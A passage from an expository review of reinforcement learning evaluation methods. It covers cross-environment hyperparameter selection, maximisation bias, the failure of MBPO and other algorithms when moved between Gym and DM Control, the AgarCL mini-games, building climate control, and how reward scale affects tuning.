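The same data also show how often an ordinary paper would rank the four algorithms wrongly. Patterson and colleagues drew small random samples from their 250 runs to imitate 10,000 papers, each of which tuned every algorithm separately in each environment. This is how often the order came out wrong:

| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
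| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

If the errors in different environments are independent, a paper with three runs per setting has about a 12% chance of getting all six orders right. With 30 runs, far more than most papers use, the chance is still only about 57%.

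The same algorithm with the same setting can succeed in some runs and fail in others. When Patterson and colleagues ran DQN on Cartpole with the default setting from Stable Baselines3, a popular software library, about 70% of the runs got a return near 20, which counts as complete failure. The other 30% reached about 250. The average was about 89, a return that hardly any run got. An experimenter with three runs has a 34% chance of seeing only failures and a 3% chance of seeing only successes.

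Tuning makes this worse because it picks whichever setting had the highest average. If all 48 settings in a sweep behaved exactly like the Cartpole default, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one succeeded three times out of three. The experimenter would then report a return of 250 for an algorithm that averages 89. This is called maximisation bias, and it grows with the number of settings tried.

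Rerunning the winning setting with fresh seeds removes the inflation from its score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to experiments by four of the five people who developed the CHS, recommends this as a reasonable start but warns that it doesn't repair a bad choice. If the wrong setting won by luck, more runs will only measure that setting's performance more precisely.

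The CHS is less affected by this because each setting's average combines 18 runs, three in each of six environments, instead of three. With ten or fewer seeds, the bias for DQN was several times larger under per-environment tuning than under the CHS. Patterson and colleagues simulated 10,000 papers that used the CHS, with three seeds for choosing settings and 250 for the final evaluation. All of them correctly ranked ESARSA first overall, followed by QLearning, DeepQ and DQN. However, ranking algorithms by their average over six environments is easier than answering the question in the table, and the results for individual environments still varied from one simulated paper to the next.

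The cost comparison also needs some care. Patterson and colleagues put the CHS experiment at 1,762 hours of processor time, and the conventional experiment with ten runs per setting at about 2,208. A deep run takes 20 minutes and a tile-coding run two, so the sums are easy to check:

| | Sweep | Final evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHS, 3 runs per setting | 662 hours | 1,100 hours | 1,762 hours |
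| Per-environment tuning, 10 runs per setting | 1,920 + 288 hours | none | 2,208 hours |

The conventional experiment takes more computing time than the CHS experiment, even though it has no final evaluation, because its sweep is larger. Running the same three-run sweep and then giving each environment's own best setting 250 runs would also take 1,762 hours. Using a single setting makes the choice from a small sweep more trustworthy. The whole CHS experiment would cost about $40 on rented computers, which matters to university groups.

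### Tuning on a few of the environments

Bellemare and colleagues advised tuning on five Atari games and reporting results on the rest. Patterson and colleagues tried a version of this with their six environments. In each simulated paper, they picked two environments at random, chose each algorithm's setting based on those two, and scored the algorithm with that setting on all six.

When settings were tuned on two of the six environments with three seeds each, only about 40% of the simulated papers ranked the four algorithms correctly. The interval for DQN's score on Lunar Lander ran from 0.05 to 0.98, nearly the whole scale. With 100 seeds, the rankings were still unstable and less reliable than those from the full CHS, even though each setting got 200 runs instead of 18. Extra seeds make the estimates for the two environments more precise but add no information about the other four. Even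 tuning on four of the six environments with 100 seeds did not separate QLearning from ESARSA.

The 40% figure doesn't apply directly to Atari, where tuning used five games rather than two. Atari games are also more alike than Cliff World and Lunar Lander, since they share a screen format and a joystick. Still, the result points in the same direction as the Atari evidence on batch size, where the old tuning games were a poor guide to the others.

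In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) compared DQN with Rainbow on several groups of Atari games that researchers have used to save computation. The ranking of the two algorithms could change dramatically with the group. Castro, who also worked on the study of 108,000 training runs, still supports the old rule of tuning on one set of games and testing on another.

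The CHS breaks this rule because it picks the setting in the same environments where it scores the algorithm. A good CHS score shows that at least one tested setting suits all six environments, but not that the setting would work in a seventh. The paper comes closest to testing this in its experiment with two tuning environments, where settings chosen elsewhere were likely to do worse than random on Lunar Lander. Patterson and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are too sensitive for tuning on a subset of environments to save computation reliably. The rule can still be the right test, because a user with a new problem also starts with settings chosen elsewhere.

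### A larger trial with simulated robots

Patterson and colleagues then applied the CHS to the DeepMind Control Suite, 28 simulated environments in which an agent moves jointed bodies and other physical systems. They used it to settle a disagreement about DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the force on a joint. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions. Its designers used Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which each random push resembles the one before, while later researchers replaced it with independent Gaussian noise and said the change made no difference.

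The trial covered 36 settings for each version, with three runs in each of the 28 environments, then 30 runs per environment with the winning setting. It took about 1.3 years of computing on a graphics processor. The two kinds of noise had practically the same average score. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise was ahead in only 10 of the 28 environments, and by a large margin only in one where a simulated walker has to run. Patterson and colleagues point out that even that margin may come from the compromise setting.

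They consider the debate settled. The result is good evidence for anyone who plans to use a fixed setting, but the best setting is at the edge of the grid. It has the lowest learning rate they tried for the critic, DDPG's value estimate, and the highest ratio of the policy's learning rate to the critic's. In their own guide, they advise widening the range when the best value is at its boundary. So a better fixed setting may exist outside the grid, and they don't know which kind of noise would work better with it.

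### The objection that people do tune

Most people who apply reinforcement learning do some tuning. For instance, *Efficient Environment Design for Multi-Robot Navigation via Continuous Control* (2025) gave each algorithm 20 trials with Optuna, a hyperparameter search program. One could therefore object that the CHS penalizes an algorithm for a mistake no user would make, such as keeping a DeepQ setting that lands a spacecraft worse than random play when a short search could find a good one.

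Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, want researchers to tune better and more openly. They recommend using search programs to explore a broad range of values, with separate sets of seeds for tuning and testing. They found that such programs often beat hand tuning with less computation. Even the guide by the CHS's developers accepts tuning a new algorithm for each environment, because poor results after extensive tuning suggest a problem with the algorithm itself.

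The main argument for judging an algorithm by one setting is that a tuned score leaves out the computation spent on tuning. Jordan and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with an extreme case, an algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. A long enough search would find an excellent policy, and the algorithm would top the results table without having learned anything. Ordinary tuning has the same problem to a lesser degree. For example, tuning can determine how much exploration an environment needs, but the resulting improvement is reported as the algorithm's own.

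Some users also cannot search for good settings. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of cooling a data centre, where trying even a handful of settings on the real system may be unrealistic. Searching is also difficult when a system has no simulator or only a slow one, or when a bad policy would be dangerous. Users can tune on a similar environment first, but the settings may not carry over. In the robot navigation study, all 20 trials took place in one variation of the environment, and the resulting learning rate was too high for most of the other variations.

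The CHS could be harsher. It scores each algorithm at the best of several dozen settings. Jordan and colleagues had proposed drawing each run's hyperparameters at random from a range fixed in advance, which measures how an algorithm does when nobody knows the right values.

The objection still partly applies to a user with a fast simulator and time for 20 trials, since neither a fixed setting nor an exhaustive search describes that user's situation. The 2020 proposal accommodates this case by allowing an algorithm to include its own tuning program, provided that the tuning counts against the same training budget and carries nothing over between runs. Another option is to report the fixed and tuned scores together, as Adkins and colleagues do in their measure of hyperparameter sensitivity.

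### What benchmarks are for

Patterson and colleagues want better rankings, but Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that the field should put so much effort into them. Adam White and Martha White worked on both *Position* and the CHS.

Their first argument is that reliable comparisons take too much computation. They ran eight standard algorithms in 14 classic environments, about 334,000 times for each pair of algorithm and environment, and checked how well smaller samples reproduced the results. The usual confidence intervals became trustworthy only at around 100 seeds per pair. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm won everywhere. Highly cited papers often use one, three or five seeds, so reliable results would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. That is feasible in Cartpole, but not in environments where each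 run takes many hours.

This doesn't contradict the good results of the CHS with three seeds, because the CHS uses those seeds only to choose the setting and 250 more to evaluate it. The DM Control trial used 30 seeds per environment, fewer than the 100 that Jordan and colleagues ask for, though they also found that averaging over more environments reduces the uncertainty.

Their second argument, which would hold even with unlimited computation, is that a benchmark shows which algorithm performed best but not why. They contrast benchmarking with scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 131 included benchmarking and only 51 included such an experiment.

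One example compared ways of getting an agent to explore a small grid of four rooms. It measured how good the agent's policy had become in every state, including those it rarely visits. Restarting the agent in rarely visited states improved the policy across much more of the grid, a difference that a table of final returns could easily hide. For someone whose own environment has states that are hard to reach, this result is much more useful than a ranking on 14 other environments.

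Castro reaches a similar view from work on Atari games. He argues that chasing higher scores leads researchers to overfit their benchmarks, and that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its hyperparameters than on its mathematics. For example, DQN improved significantly when he and a colleague just replaced its original optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, with Adam.

The Atari benchmark itself varies between software libraries. In games that give the player several lives, losing one ends the episode by default in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 but not in Dopamine and Gymnasium. A researcher who moves an algorithm to another library may therefore change the environment without knowing it, and Castro found that this setting alone can have a large effect on DQN's results.

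Castro wants researchers to keep using Atari but to report results game by game and look for patterns, such as the kind of game in which a method helps and whether the gain holds under other hyperparameters. He would give much less weight to averages. The DeepQ result supports him, since the curves for Cliff World and Lunar Lander showed a failure that did not show up in the overall ranking. However, per-environment results were often wrong with few seeds, while the average over six environments was stable with three, so a researcher who follows Castro's advice needs many more runs.

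### Why PPO is still in use

PPO is about ten years old, and many researchers have published algorithms that beat it on benchmarks. Vinitsky (2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that PPO is still used because there is no agreed way to judge from benchmark results which algorithm is better.

Vinitsky starts from the claim that nobody cares about Atari scores for their own sake. Every paper on a new algorithm implies that its gains will carry over to some other, unnamed problem, which he calls the "hidden challenge problem". He argues that computer vision had an easier time because its main benchmark, ImageNet, was interesting in its own right and resembled the problems people wanted to solve. Reinforcement learning has no such benchmark. *Building2Building* (2026), which presents a new benchmark outside games and robotics, likewise calls it unclear whether a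 decade of gains in those two areas extends beyond them. Readers who can't tell whether a paper's results will carry over take its idea and ignore its scores.

PPO's reputation doesn't depend on such numbers, because it has already worked in games, robotics and language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on training language models, lists it among the algorithms that popularised training on human feedback. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a PPO agent for 20 billion steps in Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration that is hard for learning agents. The agent earned 71% of the maximum return.

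According to Vinitsky, a newer technique earns the same trust only if it has produced a spectacular result. He lists several that have, including prioritised replay, and adds that any of them could make performance worse on the next problem.

Vinitsky calls this a theory and offers no survey of users to support it. It is plausible, but a record of successes is a biased sample, because people who try PPO first give it more chances to succeed than its rivals get, and they seldom publish the failures. The record also doesn't show that one PPO setting works everywhere. Vinitsky writes of "tweaked variants", and even PPO's designers changed its hyperparameters between benchmarks. The record supports the belief that PPO will work after some adjustment, which is a weaker claim than a good score on the CHS would support.

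He proposes testing each change in very many environments and keeping it only if it beats the previous best under a fixed ranking rule. Software such as PufferLib, which reimplements environments in fast C code, makes this practical. He concedes that these environments would still be stand-ins for the problems people care about. Fast environments also favour algorithms that need a lot of experience and little computation per step. PPO is one of these, so it would have an advantage over DQN and its descendants, which reuse each stored step many times.

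## Algorithms moved to environments they were not tuned on

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) is the standard reference on how fragile these results are. The researchers ran four algorithms, including PPO, on simulated robots and found that the best algorithm changed from robot to robot. The best network size and activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) also depended on the algorithm and the robot. They also ran a single setting ten times, split the runs into two groups of five, and got average learning curves that looked as if they came from different algorithms. Agarwal, Patterson and their colleagues later found the same problem with small numbers of seeds, and the 108,000 Atari runs showed the same dependence on the environment. Henderson and colleagues tested only one family of robot tasks, though. More recent work has moved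 algorithms to a second family, where some of them stop learning altogether.

### Two versions of a hopping robot

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Researchers use two versions of it, one from OpenAI Gym, a popular collection of environments, and one from the DeepMind Control Suite (DM Control). Both run on the same physics engine, MuJoCo, and a reader of a results table could easily take them for the same task. They differ in three main ways:

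| | Gym | DM Control |
|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent controls | 3 | 4 |
| Reward | bonuses for staying upright and moving forward, minus a small cost for large forces | between 0 and 1 at every step |
| After a fall | the episode ends | the episode runs on to step 1,000 |

In Gym, a fall ends the episode, so the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned, and the next episode starts with the robot upright. In DM Control, the robot can lie on the ground for hundreds of steps earning nothing, so the agent gets far fewer rewards to learn from.

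In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran three algorithms on both versions, with 30 seeds each and the hyperparameters from the original papers or their reference code. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns from a replay buffer, like DQN, but handles continuous actions and earns a bonus for keeping its policy random. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) is SAC plus a learned model of the environment, which supplies most of the training data. Aligned Latent Models (ALM) also learns a model, but it works on a compressed representation of the state. Their designers had originally tested all three on Gym. To see how much the early ending matters, Voelcker and colleagues added a third version, in which Gym's episodes continue after a fall.

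| | Gym | Gym, no early ending | DM Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | learns to hop | about the same | struggles |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggles | earns nothing |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | about the same | earns nothing |

A researcher who tested only on Gym would conclude that a learned model helps, while one who tested only on DM Control would conclude that it breaks a working algorithm. The early ending explains some of MBPO's trouble but not ALM's, since ALM copes without it in Gym and still earns nothing in DM Control. Some model-based methods can make progress on the DM Control version. TD-MPC2 is one of the best recent algorithms, which reach about 500 of a possible 1,000 points there.

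The fourth algorithm tested, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), ignores the reward and tries to learn many behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. On Gym's Hopper, its designers had reported a variety of hops and other movements. On the DM Control version, it mostly learned to fall into a distinct pose within 50 to 100 steps and stay there. Static poses are easy to tell apart, and DM Control does not discourage them by ending the episode when the hopper falls. DIAYN's designers had no reason to notice that it relied on Gym ending episodes early.

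The two Hoppers differ even in their number of joints, so results on them might reasonably disagree. Voelcker and colleagues argue that differences this small should not matter so much. They contrast Hopper with image recognition, where the ranking of algorithms held when researchers collected a new test set for ImageNet. Even if the Hoppers are best seen as different problems, someone choosing an algorithm faces much the same difficulty, because their own environment will probably differ from any benchmark at least as much as the Hoppers differ from each other.

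Voelcker and colleagues retuned MBPO and ALM on DM Control, but this tuning, which they describe as moderate, didn't help. Their result left open whether the failure was specific to one robot and whether a wider search would have fixed it.

### Synthetic data that helps in Gym and hurts in DM Control

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) studied both questions in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, using the same hyperparameters on six Gym tasks and 15 DM Control tasks, with six seeds per task.

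Like SimPLe on Atari, MBPO uses a learned model to generate more training data from a small amount of real experience. The agent stores each real step it takes, and seven neural networks trained on the stored steps predict what would happen if the current policy acted from states the agent has already visited. They produce 400 synthetic steps for every real one. SAC then trains on a mixture that is 95% synthetic.

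Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that MBPO matched or beat plain SAC on the six Gym tasks but usually did worse on DM Control. They first reported that it never improved on an untrained policy in six of the 15 DM Control tasks, and later put the number at seven: two Hopper tasks, three with a humanoid and two with a four-legged robot. ALM failed in the same way, but it learned well on these tasks once they removed its synthetic data. MBPO had been cited about a thousand times by late 2024, yet they found only two earlier studies that had tried it on DM Control. They estimate that the original code would have taken over 100 days on a graphics processor to produce one of their figures, and they wrote a faster version that needed about four.

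In the paper's text, SAC makes one network update per real step and MBPO makes twenty, but the hyperparameter table lists twenty for both. If the text is right, the two algorithms differ in more than their use of synthetic data. A separate experiment varied only the share of synthetic data in each batch. On Hopper and humanoid standing tasks, returns fell as the share rose, and for the humanoid even a small share reduced them severely.

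They then tried to rescue MBPO on DM Control:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 174 settings of the learned model | no consistent learning |
| Replacing the learned model with the simulator itself | learning on tasks where MBPO had failed, but no consistent gain over SAC on four of six tasks |
| Layer normalisation in the value network | fewer extreme value estimates, but still no consistent gain over SAC |
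| Resetting the learned model periodically | no effect |
| Resetting SAC's networks every 20,000 steps | large gains on the four-legged robot, some on humanoid walking, none elsewhere |

The resets helped plain SAC too, and with them it still beat MBPO on most tasks.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 MBPO settings in 441 runs. They tested 93 of them on the Hopper standing task, with three seeds each and 50,000 steps per run. The best run briefly reached a return of 93 and then collapsed, whereas SAC averages about 300 after the same number of steps. They tested the other 81 on both the Hopper and humanoid standing tasks, with one seed per task and 200,000 steps per run. This is a much more thorough search than most users would attempt, but it varied only the size, training and use of the learned model. Every run in the larger search kept the share of synthetic data at 95%. A search that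 varied this share would probably have lowered it to zero, which turns MBPO back into SAC.

### Two faults in the learned model

Ten months later, the same team identified the cause in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025). They compared MBPO on a Gym task, where it works, and a humanoid standing task, where it fails. They trained the learned model on experience that SAC had already collected, so that a poor policy could not spoil the data.

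The first fault was in the rewards. MBPO's networks predict the change in the state and the reward together, under a single training objective. In a simplified case, that objective is squared error, one state variable changes by about 10 per step, and the reward is about 0.5. A 10% error in predicting the state change then adds 1 to the loss, while always predicting zero reward adds only 0.25. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by correcting the state error than by learning the reward. On the humanoid task, the predicted rewards clustered near zero, although many of the real ones were much higher. Almost all of SAC's training data came from these predictions, so its value estimates fell and gave no basis for choosing one action over another.

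The second fault was that the networks predicted the difference between the next state and the current one, which is common practice because most quantities change slowly. Predicting the difference made the networks far more uncertain in the humanoid task than in the Gym task, which made the synthetic steps unreliable.

The repair has two parts. The networks predict the next state directly, and each prediction target $y_i$, including the reward, is first rescaled by its own running mean and standard deviation:

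$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{y_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A relative error in the reward is now penalised about as much as an equal relative error in a joint angle. With both changes and the old hyperparameters, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had previously learned nothing, and it kept its good results on all six Gym tasks. The changes also made two algorithms derived from MBPO work on the humanoid standing task. Both algorithms try to discard or penalise synthetic steps that look uncertain, but that had not been enough.

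The repaired MBPO still fails on the two Hopper tasks. The robot's observation includes a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and the networks predict a bell curve, which represents such jumps badly. Without the sensor, MBPO matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

The repaired version's success is hard to reconcile with the team's earlier finding that MBPO did worse than SAC on four of six tasks even with a perfect model. A repaired but imperfect model should not do so well. The two sets of tasks are not identical, which may explain some of the difference. The repaired version's results on 11 tasks are still good evidence that the diagnosis is largely right.

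### What a failed search can prove

Unlike Rainbow's failure on the Atari 100k benchmark, MBPO's failure does not seem fixable by retuning alone. Van Hasselt and colleagues fixed Rainbow by changing only the values of its existing hyperparameters. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 settings of MBPO without success, then fixed it by changing how its model works.

The distinction between hyperparameters and the rest of an algorithm's design is not firm. Whether to rescale the targets is chosen before training, so by the usual definition it is a hyperparameter, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues counted a similar choice, the type of normalisation, among theirs. MBPO had a single built-in setting for target rescaling. A search covers only the options someone has listed, so 441 failed runs are good evidence that no value of the listed hyperparameters works, but they are not evidence about the rest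 of the design.

Even if both changes had been among the options, the common method of changing one hyperparameter at a time from the default, as in the large Atari study, would probably have missed the solution. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested each change alone on all seven tasks, with three seeds per version. Rescaling the targets brought modest gains, and direct prediction left returns close to those of a random policy, so a one-at-a-time search would have kept the first change and dropped the second.

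A search guided by the model's average error could also go wrong, because some of the 174 settings reduced that error without improving the policy. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the error over the next observation and the reward together, so the model could get a small reward entirely wrong with little effect on the combined error. Looking at the predicted rewards separately revealed the problem immediately.

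### One game cut into six

In the third case, the algorithms did learn, but settings that worked well in one environment failed in a closely related one. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgarCL, a research version of the online game Agar.io. The player steers a round cell that grows by eating pellets and smaller cells, and moves more slowly as it gets larger. The reward is the change in the cell's mass.

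Since the full game is very hard, Mohamed and colleagues also made simpler mini-games. Six involve only eating pellets. They differ in whether the pellets form a square path or lie scattered, in whether the cell steadily loses mass, and in whether it starts small (a mass of 25) or large (1,000). Mohamed and colleagues tuned DQN, PPO and SAC separately on each one. These are the learning rates they chose for PPO, in the versions with a fixed episode length:

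| Pellets | No mass loss, small start | Mass loss, small start | Mass loss, large start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square path | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Scattered | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |

Adding mass loss lowered the chosen learning rate tenfold on the square path and raised it tenfold with scattered pellets. Other hyperparameters changed too, including the clipping range and the number of passes over each batch of experience.

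They then swapped the settings within each row, so that each algorithm played each game with the settings chosen for the other two as well as with those chosen for that game. PPO's performance often collapsed with a setting from another game. DQN's best performance hardly changed. SAC sometimes did better with a setting chosen for another game than with the one chosen for the game it was playing.

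SAC's result means the search must sometimes have picked the wrong setting for a game, because the best setting can't lose on that game to another from the same search. SAC's grid has 108 combinations, and Mohamed and colleagues had the compute for only three seeds for each, which they acknowledge is too few. They reran each winner with ten new seeds, but a rerun can't correct a wrong choice. The SAC swaps are therefore weak evidence about whether its best setting differs between games, and some of the pattern in PPO's learning rates may also be due to luck.

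PPO's collapse is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on having found the best settings. A setting that won in one game failed in another, where a different setting worked. Anyone who borrows a published setting risks the same failure, which retuning fixes. Mohamed and colleagues conclude more broadly that no single setting is robust across all the tasks. Swapping the winning settings between games can't show this, because the CHS might still find a setting that wins in no game but does well in all of them.

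DQN's stability is also less impressive than it sounds. In the versions without episodes, none of the three algorithms learned anything on two of the square-path games, so a change of setting couldn't hurt DQN there. The games DQN did learn share their rules and screen format, unlike the six environments across which Patterson and colleagues found no single learning rate that worked.

Retuning did not work on every mini-game. In one, the agent faces a larger, motionless opponent across a line of viruses. The agent has to feed the viruses until they break the opponent up, and then eat the pieces. Mohamed and colleagues tuned all three algorithms on this game, and all three learned to sit still. A human player scored 870, and the best algorithm scored −5. The likely cause is that exploration is difficult, as in Montezuma's Revenge, and a different learning rate would not change that.

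It is less clear why all three algorithms also failed in the full game, because they ran there with settings taken from one of the mini-games. Mohamed and colleagues chose not to tune them for the full game because an agent that is supposed to keep learning indefinitely has no natural training length, and tuning it for 160 million frames would favour that length. Tuning would also have been slow, as one run of SAC takes more than a week. PPO's settings transfer poorly even between the mini-games, so its failure in the full game may come from the settings, the algorithm or both.

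### Other simulators and real buildings' heating

Evidence from outside games is thinner. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 9,600 policies in one of two physics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, with randomly drawn settings of four algorithms. They then measured how much return each policy lost in the other simulator. The experiment tests how well trained policies transfer, not how well the settings work for training new policies in the second simulator. Its score is also misleading for choosing settings, because a policy that has learned nothing has little return to lose. The setting that scored best has a discount factor of about 0.82, at which a reward ten steps later counts for only 14% of its value. A SAC policy trained with something close to the worst setting lost 5,175 points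 on a running task, which probably means that it had learned to run very well in the first simulator.

The heating and cooling experiments in *Building2Building* fit the question better, because they trained PPO from scratch on each building with the same settings. The experiments covered eight buildings of each of six types, and each run lasted five million steps, or about 48 years of simulated operation. *Building2Building* compared PPO with a rule-based controller of the kind used in real buildings. Both receive penalties for missing the target temperature, and the score is PPO's total penalty divided by the controller's, so a score below 1 means that PPO did better.

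For houses that had to hold a constant temperature, the median score was 0.09 in one season and 3.23 in the other. PPO beat the controller in all eight houses in the first season and in none in the second, although the algorithm, setting and buildings were the same. In shops, PPO beat the controller in only two of 64 comparisons across all tasks and seasons. Some of the variation may come from the controller, since a small error by PPO looks large when the controller is nearly perfect. The controller also had an advantage because it was tuned for each building type and climate. PPO was not retuned, so these results show that its performance with one setting was very uneven, but not that a different setting would do better in the shops.

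The designers also ran into the problem with the reward's weight on energy use. They had divided energy use by the rule-based controller's typical consumption so that a given weight would have the same effect in every building. At high weights, PPO learned to switch off the heating and cooling in small offices, while in medium offices the same weights hardly changed the temperature. They settled on a weight of 0.5, which did not produce a policy of switching the system off in any of their test buildings.

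## Why the best setting changes with the environment

The effect of most hyperparameters depends on properties of the environment, such as the size of its rewards or the number of decisions the agent makes each second, so the same value can have a different effect in a new environment. Experiments have isolated this dependence for reward scale. They have also shown that the best values of the discount factor, Adam's ε, the multi-step length and the batch size change between environments, though the usual explanations for this are plausible rather than proven.

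### Reward scale and randomness

SAC, and usually PPO too, adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. Its weight is the entropy coefficient $\beta$. If a new environment pays $c$ times as much for the same behaviour, the agent maximises

$$\sum_t \left(c\,r_t + \beta H_t\right) = c \sum_t \left(r_t + \frac{\beta}{c} H_t\right)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$. The factor $c$ in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the coefficient by $c$. With rewards 100 times larger, a coefficient of 0.01 acts like 0.0001.

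For a single choice between two actions, the best policy under this objective favors the higher-value action with odds of $e^{d/\beta}$ to 1, where $d$ is the difference in their values and $\beta$ is the coefficient. With a difference of 0.02 and a coefficient of 0.01, the odds are about 7 to 1, so the agent still tries the worse action 12% of the time. If all rewards are 100 times larger, the difference is 2 and the odds are $e^{200}$ to 1. The agent will then almost never try the action it rates lower, even if its estimates are wrong.

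SAC's designers met this problem at once. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, fixed the coefficient at 1 and multiplied the rewards instead, which amounts to the same thing. They varied the multiplier on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When it was too small, the policy became almost uniformly random and ignored the reward. When it was too large, the agent learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck on a poor policy. They used the same learning rate and discount factor for every robot, but not the same multiplier:

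| Robot | Reward multiplier | Equivalent entropy coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5 | 0.2 |
| Humanoid, OpenAI Gym version | 20 | 0.05 |
| Humanoid, rllab version | 10 | 0.1 |

The two humanoids come from different software libraries, and one has 17 controls while the other has 21. Like the two Hoppers, they look like the same task but need different values.

Later versions of SAC adjust the coefficient during training to keep the entropy near a target. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the target is −1 for each control, so it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. Setting a minimum for the coefficient can bring that dependence back. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trains SAC to steer an underwater vehicle along a pipeline and keeps the coefficient from falling below 0.018.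 If the rewards were a thousand times larger, that minimum would be a thousand times smaller relative to them.

However, many PPO implementations rescale the advantages, the estimates of how much better than average each action was, within every batch. This cancels $c$ in the policy's objective, so the same entropy coefficient has the same effect when rewards grow. If reward scale were the main reason PPO needs retuning, rescaling should reduce that need. Adkins and colleagues tested three ways of rescaling advantages on five simulated robots. All three raised PPO's score when it was tuned for each robot separately, but they also raised its hyperparameter sensitivity, which is how much PPO gains from separate tuning compared with using the best single setting for all the robots. So there must be other reasons why the best setting changes.

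### Reward scale and the value network

Larger rewards raise the values that the network must learn to predict. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt et al., 2016) shows that, under plain gradient descent, this affects the lower layers more than the last layer. The adjustment to a lower layer is proportional to the prediction error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both grow with the values being predicted. If rewards become 100 times larger, the last layer's adjustments grow 100-fold and the lower layers' grow 10,000-fold. A learning rate that suited the old rewards would then make training unstable.

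Adam removes most of this growth because it divides each step by the typical size of the gradient. The steps then stay the same size even when larger rewards put the target values further away. Suppose the last layer computes a weighted sum of 512 inputs, each close to 1, and Adam raises every weight by 0.0001 per update. The output then rises by about 0.05 per update. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every decision has a return of 100 at a discount of 0.99, which the output reaches after about 2,000 updates. With rewards of 100, the return is 10,000 and the output needs about 195,000 updates, twice as many as DER makes in a run of 100,000 decisions. Changes in the lower layers would reduce both counts, but the output would still have to move 100 times as far.

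Van Hasselt and colleagues measured gradient sizes for Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on 57 Atari games. With the games' original rewards, the typical size varied between games by a factor of more than a million. They conclude that no single learning rate could work for all the games, because the updates would be far too small on some and far too large on others. Clipping the rewards to between −1 and 1 reduced the variation to a factor of almost 10,000. Pop-Art, their method of rescaling the learning targets using their running average and spread, reduced it to less than 100.

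The highest possible scores on Atari range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on all 57 games with one setting, and it did much worse without reward clipping than with it. Removing clipping changes both the size of the rewards and the goal of the game, so this result alone doesn't show that size caused the drop. However, adding techniques from DreamerV3 recovered most of the lost performance, and the one that mattered most only compresses the values that the network predicts. This suggests that scale was the main cause.

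### What clipping changes

An agent trained on rewards clipped to [−1, 1] can't distinguish a reward of 10 from one of 100. In games where every reward is at least 1, it learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but a clipped agent receives a reward of 1 for either. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the Pop-Art agent, which trained on the true rewards, learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

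Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was 0.4%. It did far better on Gopher and Centipede and far worse on Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent rushed to shoot the mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor, which makes both agents too short-sighted to learn that rushing to the mothership lowers the total score.

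Clipping therefore makes the games comparable and also biases the agent toward collecting many small rewards, which is usually a good way to play Atari games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) makes this point and names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve. The same bias may not suit other domains.

Clipping also leaves small rewards unchanged. Atari scores are whole numbers, so clipping rewards there gives the same result as replacing each one with its sign, as Mnih and colleagues did. A reward of 0.01, however, stays at 0.01 when clipped but becomes 1 under the sign rule. Clipping therefore doesn't help a user who moves DQN to a robot whose rewards lie between 0 and 1.

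### Time scale

A discount factor $\gamma$ makes an agent look roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions ahead. How long that is depends on how often the agent acts:

| Discount factor | Decisions ahead | Atari (15 a second) | Robot (50 a second) | Weight of a reward 1,000 decisions away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
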